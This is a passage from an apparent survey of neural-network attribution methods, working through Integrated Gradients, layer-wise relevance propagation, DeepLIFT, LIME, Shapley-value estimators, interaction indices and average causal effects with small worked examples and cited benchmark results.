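However, the effect of $a$ in a product depends on $b$. Raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 2 to the product when $b$ is 2, 5 when $b$ is 5, and 100 when $b$ is 100. Integrated Gradients averages this effect over the values that $b$ takes along the path, which gives 3.5 when $b$ goes from 2 to 5 and 51 when $b$ goes from 2 to 100. Giving $a$ the same score in both cases would hide that $a$ matters more when $b$ is large.

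Chattopadhyay and colleagues are right that $b$ alone accounts for the difference between the two inputs, but (2, 2) is the wrong baseline for explaining it. With (3, 5) as the baseline for (3, 100), $a$ scores 0 and $b$ scores 285, the entire rise from 15 to 300. Their own method averages over the other features to find what setting $a$ to 3 does in general, which is also useful but describes the function rather than a single prediction.

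### Sharing out the output layer by layer

Another family of methods changes the backward pass itself. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the output as a quantity to share out. Each node passes its share, called its relevance, back to the nodes that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If node $i$ has value $a_i$ and is connected to node $k$ by weight $w_{ik}$, it receives

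$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

For example, a network with two hidden nodes might compute $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the input (1, 2). The first hidden node has value 3 and adds 6 to the output, so its relevance is 6. The second has value 2 and subtracts 2, so its relevance is −2. The output is 4. Of the first node's value, 1 came from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, so they receive 2 and 4 of its relevance. The second node's −2 goes entirely to $x_2$. Both features end up with a relevance of 2, and the total is still 4.

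The total relevance stays the same at every layer, apart from any share that goes to the constants nodes add to their sums. Sarpong and Commey note that on ReLU networks without such constants, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. The rule's division can produce large scores when contributions nearly cancel. If a node receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule multiplies the node's relevance by 50 and −49. Practical versions add a small number to the denominator to limit this.

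DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) instead divides the change in output from a baseline among the inputs. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline, records how much each node's value differs, and uses ratios of these changes in place of slopes. Consider $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ again, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The quantity inside the ReLU changes by −2, from 1 to −1, and the ReLU's output changes by −1, from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, whereas the slope at the input is 0. Working back to $x$ gives (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and multiplying by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the full change in output.

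DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass after these two runs, and it satisfies completeness. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that DeepLIFT's basic rule is equivalent to applying Integrated Gradients one layer at a time.

How much this helps depends on the task. When Shrikumar and colleagues erased pixels to turn one handwritten digit into another, Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that flat regions were not a common problem there. But on simulated DNA, gradient times input gave too much weight to sequences that only weakly resembled the ones the network was meant to detect.

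Applying a rule layer by layer means giving up implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) both give 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both give 0. In $f$, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves every contribution and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the inner ReLU turns the rise of 3 in $x_1$ into a rise of 2, and the outer ReLU leaves the contributions unchanged, so DeepLIFT's scores are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both functions.

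*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without the axiom, scores might reflect the network's architecture and not just the function it computes. Someone studying how a network works may want scores that reflect the architecture, because implementation-invariant scores, like rules about inputs, cannot distinguish the two XOR networks that reach the same answers through different hidden nodes. But $f$ and $g$ differ only in where the designer subtracted 1, and people rarely want an explanation to reveal that.

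### Adapting the rules to language models

Most language models are *transformers*, networks built around attention heads. An attention head multiplies the information from each word by a weight that determines how much of it to use, and both factors depend on the input. The original LRP rule covers sums, so researchers had to decide how to share relevance between the factors of a product.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to divide relevance between the attention weights and the information from the words. Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the information from the words. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) gives half to each factor and continues back through the calculation of the weights. Arras and colleagues show that both methods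 can run as gradient times input with a modified backward pass, which makes them fast and fairly simple to program.

The equal split makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Their scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. In either order, setting any one of the numbers to zero would reduce the product from 24 to 0.

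You et al. also compared the scores with the effect of removing each word, using BERT, an early transformer, on film reviews. Scores computed by treating the attention weights as constants matched these effects better than AttnLRP's scores did, especially in the middle and later layers. AttnLRP had done better in tests that insert or delete many words in order of their scores, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the test.

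Researchers now often use these methods to score a model's internal components as well as its input words. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared such scores with the measured effect of replacing each component's activity with its activity on another prompt. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, scores based on plain gradients correlated with the measured effects at 0.006, and scores based on LRP rules at 0.956. This was among the largest gaps they found, and the improvement for attention heads was smaller. On another task, their method was about as faithful as Integrated Gradients and needed less computation.

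*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the scores directly, so that keeping only the highest-scoring components preserves the model's behaviour. The method came first on a public benchmark for locating important components, well ahead of the gradient-based methods tested in the paper. But Integrated Gradients was nearly as good, and sometimes better, at finding very small sets of components that preserved the model's answers.

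The older methods remain in use. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients, with 50 points on the path, to find which words in a prompt make a model classify it as a test rather than real use. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the basic operations that software records for the backward pass, so LRP doesn't need new rules for each architecture.

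### What scores add to rules

Scores can distinguish the two applicants for whom the loan rule gave the same result, one earning 30,100 with no debt and the other earning 90,000 and owing 4,900. Suppose the lender's network computes income minus four times debt, in thousands, before turning the result into a decision, and the baseline is a typical approved applicant who earns 60,000 and owes 2,000. The first applicant gets −29.9 for income and +8 for debt. The second gets +30 for income and −11.6 for debt. Relative to the baseline, income counted against the first applicant and debt counted against the second.

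Gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT provide such a graded weight for every feature with one backward pass per prediction. Integrated Gradients needs one backward pass for each point on the path, but the number of points doesn't have to grow with the number of features. But unlike the rule's threshold, a score of −11.6 for debt doesn't show how much debt would have led to a refusal.

Scores can also help people find rules. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. "How many" scored highly for numerical answers, which matched an existing rule, and "total number" suggested a new one. The scores also showed that the network associated the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions.

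## Scoring inputs by removing them

Gradients show how the output responds to small changes in a feature. Another way to score a feature is to remove it and record how much the output changes. This only requires running the network on altered inputs, so it also works on models whose weights are secret.

### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest version is *occlusion*, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image networks. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, occlusion slides a patch across the image, replaces the pixels under it with a reference value and runs the network at each position. The score of patch $p$ is

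$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

If covering a dog's head lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.3, the head scores 0.6.

Occlusion misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose the lender's network approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. The network still approves the loan if we remove only the income or only the guarantor, so both features score zero, although it would reject the applicant if we removed both.

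When features matter only in combination, occlusion can overstate their total effect. For example, the XOR of two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, is 1 at (1, 0). We can remove a feature by averaging the output over its two possible values. Removing either feature lowers the output to 0.5, so each scores 0.5 and the scores add up to 1. But removing both features also lowers the output to 0.5, so their combined effect is only 0.5.

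### Fitting a linear model near the input

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, dates from 2016 and alters many features at once. It generates altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Copies that are more similar to the original count for more. In Sarpong and Commey's notation, LIME looks for the model $g$ that minimises

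$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features a copy keeps, $x_z$ is the copy itself, $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution scores.

The scores depend on how quickly the weights fall as copies become less similar to the input. On the XOR example, the average output is 1 for copies that keep both features and 0.5 for all others. If every combination has equal weight and there is no penalty, the best linear fit gives each feature 0.25. If copies that lose both features have almost no weight, the fit gives each feature nearly 0.5, as occlusion did.

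A setting called the kernel width controls these weights, and people have found no dependable way to choose it. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that a wider kernel makes the scores more stable from one run to the next but makes the linear model fit the network less accurately. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) tested a function with a band of one class between two regions of another. Near the edges of the band, small and large neighbourhoods gave very different scores to the only feature that mattered.

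Narrow kernels also cause problems. *s-LIME* (2022) shows an example on wine data where a kernel width of 0.1 reduced every score to zero, and notes that LIME's default width for tables, 0.75, comes with no explanation. *GLIME* (2023) reports that narrow kernels give most copies such tiny weights that the scores need a great many samples to settle. It adds that the copies are often far from the input, so down-weighting the distant ones doesn't make the explanation truly local. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that instability between runs is the most frequent criticism of LIME, and that researchers still disagree about what kernel width to use.

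### The Shapley value

How much a feature adds depends on which other features are already present. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley studied the same problem in game theory, where players who earn a payoff together must divide it. He gave each player the average of what they add when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

To apply this to a prediction, we treat the features as players and define a payoff for every set $S$ of features. The payoff is given by the *value function* $v(S)$, the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. If the features are independent, we can compute $v(S)$ by fixing the features in $S$ at their actual values and averaging the model's output over random values of the rest. If the features are correlated, we can fill in the rest in more than one way, and the choice affects the scores.

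For $d$ features, which together form the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already present. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

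Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- **Completeness**, as for Integrated Gradients, but with the average output as the baseline: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always add the same amount get equal scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.

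The proof writes any value function as a constant plus a weighted sum of simple payoffs, each equal to 1 if $S$ contains every member of some group $T$ and 0 otherwise. For each such payoff, features outside $T$ never add anything, so they get zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1, so each gets $1/|T|$. Linearity then fixes all the scores for the original value function.

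For the applicant with a high income and a guarantor, suppose $v$ is 0 with neither feature and 1 with either or both. Whichever feature is added first raises $v$ by 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas occlusion scores both 0 because they are redundant.

For XOR at $(a, b) = (1, 0)$, the average output is 0.5 when neither input is known. It stays at 0.5 if we learn only that $a = 1$, because $b$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and likewise if we learn only that $b = 0$. Learning both raises it to 1.

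| Order | $a$ adds | $b$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| **$a$, then $b$** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **$b$, then $a$** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two scores add up to 0.5, the difference between the prediction and the average output. Integrated Gradients gave the same scores from the baseline (0.5, 0.5). Adding the eight noise features would change nothing, since each of them scores zero.

### What single scores conceal

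XOR's Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.25 at (1, 0) don't show that its two features work only together. The function $g(a, b) = (1 + a - b)/2$ has the same output of 1 at (1, 0), the same average of 0.5 and the same Shapley values, but its features contribute separately. Knowing only that $a = 1$ raises the expected output of $g$ to 0.75, whereas for XOR it stays at 0.5. Changing both inputs, to (0, 1), lowers $g$ to 0 but leaves XOR at 1.

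*Interaction indices* recover the difference by scoring groups of features as well as single ones. For a pair, the basic quantity is how much the two add together beyond what they add separately:

$$\Delta_{ab}\,v(S) = v(S \cup \{a, b\}) - v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\}) + v(S)$$

With no other features present, this gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 for XOR and 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0 for $g$. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of this quantity over all sets $S$ of other features. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which extends to groups of any size.

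A negative interaction means that features overlap. The interaction between the income and the guarantor is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second adds nothing once the first is present.

The Shapley interaction index scores a pair without reducing the scores of its members, so for XOR, $a$ and $b$ would each score 0.25 and the pair 0.5, which add up to 1. The related Shapley–Taylor index preserves completeness. When it covers single features and pairs, it scores $a$ and $b$ at 0 and the pair at 0.5, which is a fair description of XOR.

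### Avoiding every subset

Computing exact Shapley values requires $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, unless the model has a structure that allows a shortcut. Ensembles of decision trees have such a structure, and the TreeSHAP algorithm computes their Shapley values exactly in reasonable time.

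For other models, the simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. It is correct on average, and its variance halves when the number of sampled orders doubles. But each value of $v(S)$ helps estimate at most two features' scores, so the method is wasteful.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses each value for all the features at once. It fits a linear function to $v(S)$, as LIME does, but with no complexity penalty and with these weights:

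$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}$$

With ten features, a subset of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The fit must match $v$ exactly for the empty set and the full set. With these weights, a fit to all subsets returns the exact Shapley values. On XOR, for example, the two coefficients must add up to 0.5, but each single-feature subset pulls its coefficient towards 0, so the best fit sets both to 0.25.

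In practice, KernelSHAP fits only a sample of subsets, so its scores are estimates. *Adalina* (2026) proves that, for an unbiased version of KernelSHAP, the number of subsets needed for a given total error grows no faster than $d \log d$. Halving the permitted error quadruples this number. The paper's own method removes the $\log d$ factor. For ordinary KernelSHAP, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that about $d \log^4 d$ subsets are enough for a simple formula to describe the error well. LeverageSHAP, a variant that samples every subset size equally often, needs about $d \log^2 d$.

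Paired sampling reduces the error further. Whenever an estimator samples a set $S$, it also samples the set of all features not in $S$. Researchers used this method for years without knowing why it worked so well. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same scores as a fit that also includes a term for every pair of features.

According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026), sampling each set with its complement helps because Shapley values depend only on the difference in $v$ between the two. Adding the same amount to $v$ for both leaves every score unchanged, and sampling both lets the regression separate out this shared part. The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, models only the part of $v$ that affects the scores, and uses decision trees to find the interactions worth including.

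The table gives the estimators' average squared error on three of the eight tasks tested, at about 100 model runs per feature. Errors can be compared only within a column, because the outputs have different scales.

| | Film reviews, 14 features | Cancer, 30 features | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random orders** | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| **LeverageSHAP** | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
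| **RegressionMSR** | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| **OddSHAP** | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the sampled values, computes the trees' Shapley values and then corrects for the trees' errors. It was the most accurate on the film reviews, but OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight tasks. Both comparisons measure only how close an estimate is to the exact Shapley values, which are the same for XOR and $g$.

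### Interactions in language-model inputs

A 1,000-word prompt contains almost half a million pairs of words and over 160 million groups of three, so no method can test every group. Recent methods rely on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although each word is negative on its own. SPEX finds the double negative as an interaction. It masks different combinations of words and describes the model's output as a sum of XORs, each of which depends on whether the number of masked words in some group is odd or even. It chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications, so that it can identify from the outputs which few groups matter. This let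 it handle inputs with about 1,000 features, though it can fail if many interactions matter.

Kang and colleagues also tested a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is only one prompt, but the interaction gives a developer a more specific hypothesis to test than the SHAP scores do.

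SPEX needs around 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this number by about a factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees, learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output from the masks and then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full description on reviews and image captions.

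These trees learn from masks rather than the features' values, so they avoid the difficulty that tree-learners had with XOR during rule extraction. At (1, 0), the expected output is 1 if both features are kept and 0.5 otherwise, so a first split on either feature's mask already helps predict the output.

Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs on new masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear model without interactions. SHAP scores did worse than the linear model, and in some cases worse than always predicting the average output. This counts less against SHAP because Shapley values are meant to divide one prediction among the inputs, not to predict the output for random masks.

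ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues proposed in May 2026, also starts with boosted trees but computes their interactions exactly and much faster. It can then estimate and correct the trees' errors. This correction works best with fewer than 30 features. For larger groups of features, its variance grows so quickly that it can make the estimates worse. Without the correction, ProxySHAP can handle more than 1,000 features. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier interaction methods.

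All of these methods start over for each input. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) discusses training on KernelSHAP's objective averaged over many inputs instead, for models that answer questions about images. The features in this case are pieces of the question and the image, and there can be thousands of them.

### Using scores to choose and build rules

The players in Shapley's game can be things other than features. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) treated extracted rules as the players to find which ones could be dropped. They trained one network to classify breast tumours and another to predict diabetes, fitted a decision tree to each network's predictions, and turned each tree's paths into rules. They then computed each rule's Shapley value from a table showing which rules applied to which patients, and kept the rules with the highest values.

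| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| **Network's accuracy** | 94% | 77% |
| **All extracted rules** | 14 rules, 89% | 31 rules, 72% |
| **Rules kept** | 4 rules, 92% | 8 rules, 73% |

Most of the rules were unnecessary, and the shorter sets were slightly more accurate. Four rules were enough to diagnose tumours well. However, Alsowail and colleagues report only accuracy for the shorter sets, not fidelity, so their results don't show how closely the rules describe the network. If the breast cancer network is right on 94% of cases and the four rules on 92%, the two could agree on anything from 86% to 98% of cases. For diabetes the range is 50% to 96%.

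Alsowail and colleagues also tried removing one rule at a time, which is occlusion applied to rules. Removing rule 3 reduced accuracy on breast cancer from 89% to 36%. Removing rule 10 made almost no difference, so it was classed as redundant, yet it has one of the four highest Shapley values. Another rule may compensate when rule 10 is removed, as the guarantor did for the income. Or the disagreement may arise because the removal test measured accuracy, while the Shapley values measured the rules' contribution to the output.

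Scores can also help before rule extraction. In *Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction*, Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2022) used a local method called Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which varies features at random and measures how much the output changes. They averaged the scores over about 10% of the training examples, removed the lowest-scoring features, retrained the network on the remaining ones and used ECLAIRE to extract rules from it. They also tried a global method, which adds a layer to the network that learns a weight for each feature.

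| | Fidelity | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECLAIRE alone** | 91% | 90% | 454 ms |
| **With local scores (CIU)** | 94% | 90% | 391 ms |
| **With the global layer** | 98% | 96% | 1,200 ms |

The gain from the local scores is small. Three percentage points on a test set of about 114 tumours is three or four cases. ECLAIRE alone also did far worse on a differently built version of the network, where it produced a single-feature rule with a fidelity of 42%.

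The rules describe the retrained network, which may not use the same features as the original. Contreras and colleagues found that one measurement, based on the number of concave points in the cell outlines, appeared in nearly all their rule sets. But when they removed it from the original network's inputs and retrained, accuracy fell only from 96% to 95%, because other measurements carried similar information. Someone explaining a network already in use would therefore have to check the rules against that network's predictions.

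## Measuring the average causal effect of an input

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients score the features of one prediction at a time, whereas a rule's threshold describes what a feature does across many inputs. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed a causal score, the *average causal effect* (ACE), that can also do this. To compute it, they set a feature to a chosen value, average the output over the values the other features might have, and compare the result with a typical output.

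### The network as a structural causal model

A network already has the form of a structural causal model (SCM). Each node has an equation that computes it from the previous layer, and the inputs depend only on noise terms, which stand for whatever produced the data. Someone interested only in how inputs affect the output can remove the hidden nodes by substitution. For example, this network computes XOR when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1:

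$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

Now $a$ and $b$ are the direct causes of $y$. The substitution discards information about how the network computes its output, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

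For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the ACE is usually the average output with the feature set to 1 minus the average output with it set to 0. Most network inputs can take many values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues define a score for each value $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) = E[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \mathrm{baseline}_i$$

The baseline is the average of the first term as $\alpha$ varies evenly over the feature's whole range. Suppose the lender's network computes income minus four times debt, in thousands, and debts range from 0 to 20. A debt of 2 lowers the output by 8, while debts across the range lower it by 40 on average, so its ACE is +32. The ACE of a debt of 15 is −20. These scores are the same for every applicant, whatever their income.

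This baseline avoids having to choose a reference input, such as a black image. However, the scores need not satisfy the completeness axiom, which requires them to add up to the prediction minus a baseline prediction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave up this axiom deliberately because they wanted to measure the strength of each cause rather than divide a total among the inputs.

Gradients fit into the same framework. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny intervention on one feature while the others keep their values from a particular input. The ACE allows larger interventions and averages over the values of the other features.

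### Computing the effect

The direct way to find $E[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]$ is to set the feature to $\alpha$ in every training example, run the network on all of them and average the outputs. With 10,000 examples and 100 values of $\alpha$, that takes a million runs for each feature.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation instead. Let $\mu$ be the input in which $x_i$ equals $\alpha$ and every other feature has its mean value. Near $\mu$, the network's output is roughly

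$$f(x) \approx f(\mu) + \sum_j g_j (x_j - \mu_j) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} H_{jk} (x_j - \mu_j)(x_k - \mu_k)$$

Here $g_j$ is the slope for feature $j$ at $\mu$, and $H_{jk}$ measures how fast that slope changes as feature $k$ rises. The next step is to average both sides over the other features. A feature's average distance from its own mean is zero, because the values above the mean cancel those below it, so the first-order terms vanish. The average of the product in the last term is the covariance $C_{jk}$, which measures how far two features vary together. This leaves

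$$E[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} H_{jk} C_{jk}$$

Every covariance that involves $x_i$ is zero, since the intervention holds $x_i$ fixed.

Take $f(a, b) = ab^2$, set $a$ to 3, and suppose $b$ has mean 2 and variance 1. The output at $\mu$ is 3 × 4 = 12. The second derivative with respect to $b$ is $2a = 6$, so the second-order term adds ½ × 6 × 1 = 3, for a total of 15. This equals the exact average output, because the average of $b^2$ is 5 and 3 × 5 = 15.

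The means and covariances come from the training data and need to be computed only once. The table of second derivatives takes a lot of computation for large inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid computing it by running the network at points slightly to either side of $\mu$. On a digit-recognition network with four hidden layers, this cut the time per computation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

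They repeat the calculation at evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and fit a polynomial to the results, using a statistical procedure to choose its degree. The polynomial shows how the effect varies with the feature's value, and its average over the range is the baseline.

The derivation assumes a smooth network, so the approximation can be wrong for a network with sharp bends. In a network built only from ReLUs, the second derivatives are zero except at the bends, so the approximation reduces to the output with every other feature at its mean. In the small XOR network above, suppose $b$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $a$ is set to 0.4, the output is 0.4 when $b = 0$ and 0.6 when $b = 1$, for an average of 0.5. The approximation uses $b = 0.5$ and gives 0.9. The true average is 0.5 for every $a$ between 0 and 1, so the approximation shows an effect that doesn't exist.

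### Curves and thresholds

Chattopadhyay and colleagues drew these curves for a small network that identifies three species of iris from the length and width of their petals and sepals. Narrow petals have a positive effect on the output for *setosa*, medium ones on *versicolor* and wide ones on *virginica*. A decision tree trained on the same data separates the species with thresholds on petal width. The network's curve for each species is strongly positive within the range that the tree assigns to that species.

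A threshold marks where the answer changes, while the curve shows how strongly each petal width favours a species and whether the effect grows gradually. The curve crosses zero where the output equals its average over the feature's range, so that crossing is not a threshold. Agreement with the tree is a weaker test of the curves than agreement with a rule extracted from the network would be, because the tree learned from the data and not from the network's predictions.

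Statisticians already had a very similar tool, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues thought that no other attribution method could give such a global view. Jerome Friedman introduced *partial dependence plots* in 2001. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) defines partial dependence as the average output when one feature is fixed and the others vary as they do in the data. If no input causes another, this average is $E[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]$, and the ACE is this average minus a constant.

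Under stronger conditions, a partial dependence plot can also estimate a feature's effect on the real outcome. According to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), the other features must satisfy the *back-door criterion*. Roughly, they must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and none can be an effect of the feature. The iris curves don't estimate such an effect, because a flower's species influences its petal width, not the reverse.

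### Tests on sequences, flights and digits

The ACE at a feature's actual value can also serve as a score for a single prediction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this on sequences of at least ten numbers. The first three numbers are close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and the rest are noise around 0. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one number at a time, learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94% accuracy. To find out which numbers the network relied on, the researchers replaced each of the first three in turn with noise in a million test sequences.

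| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictions changed** | 1,956 | 9 | 0 |
| **ACE** | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.2 |

They concluded that the network ignored the third number, that its ACE of zero was correct, and that correlations between the inputs had distorted the Integrated Gradients scores. But the ACE ranks the second number above the first, although replacing the first changed over 200 times as many predictions as replacing the second. Integrated Gradients ranks all three in the same order as the replacement test. The published scores also leave out negative values, so the third number's ACE might actually be negative.

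The replacement test doesn't prove that the network ignored the third number either. The three numbers carry the same information, so the network could have relied on the other two when the third was replaced. Even replacing the first number changed only 0.2% of predictions. Replacing two or three together would have been a better test.

The evidence from flight data is weaker still. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict an aircraft's movements, then examined what affected its prediction of sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. In one flight, the aircraft landed on a slippery runway and the pilot could not brake in time. For this flight, the ACE highlighted acceleration, pitch and roll during the preceding seven seconds, which fitted the flight recorder report. For a normal flight it showed no clear pattern, while the maps from Integrated Gradients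 differed less between the two flights. However, they compared the maps by eye and used only one flight of each kind. The report also describes what happened to the aircraft, so agreement with it makes the scores plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to what the network relied on.

Another test used a network that draws handwritten digits, which made the results easier to check. Ten of the network's inputs select the digit, and ten others are meant to control its appearance. Each selecting input had a positive effect on the pixels where its digit appears. Of the other ten, one controlled rotation, one controlled size, and the rest had no visible effect. Changing the inputs and looking at the drawings confirmed these results.

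### Why the XOR features score zero

The ACE fails on the XOR example. Whatever value we set $x_1$ to, the average label is 0.5. The baseline is therefore also 0.5, and the ACE of $x_1$ is zero at every value. The same is true of $x_2$, so the ACE can't distinguish the two features that determine the label from the eight noise features.

Shapley values avoid this because they also count what a feature adds when other features are already known, whereas the ACE covers only the case in which no other feature is known.

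Averages can hide effects in less artificial functions too. Goldstein and colleagues generated data from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,[X_3 \geq 0] + \text{noise}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each feature lies between −1 and 1. The slope for $X_2$ is 5 when $X_3$ is at least zero and −5 when it is negative. These cancel, and the partial dependence plot for a model trained on the data was almost flat.

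They addressed this by drawing a separate curve for each example before averaging. For XOR, half the curves for $x_1$ would jump from 0 to 1 at 0.5 and the other half would drop from 1 to 0. On Boston housing data, the average curve suggested that the age of homes barely affected a model's predicted prices, but the separate curves showed that predictions tended to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

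*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) lists this loss among the known problems of global effects and mentions methods that report effects separately for regions where they are more uniform. It also notes that when features are correlated, partial dependence plots evaluate models on implausible combinations of feature values, the same problem that TREPAN's invented inputs had.

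Averaging also limits how well the ACE can explain one person's refusal. An applicant whose postcode decided a borderline case gets the same postcode score as everyone else from that postcode.

### Changing several features together

Intervening on both inputs together can show an interaction that averaging over one of them removes. Setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 0 raises the expected XOR output from 0.5 to 1, and this increase of 0.5 is the interaction that interaction indices measure.

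But testing pairs isn't always enough. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyses an XOR of three inputs, in which averaging over any one of them leaves the expected output at 0.5. Setting two inputs together has no effect on average, and only setting all three does. Testing every group soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, as it does for exact Shapley values.

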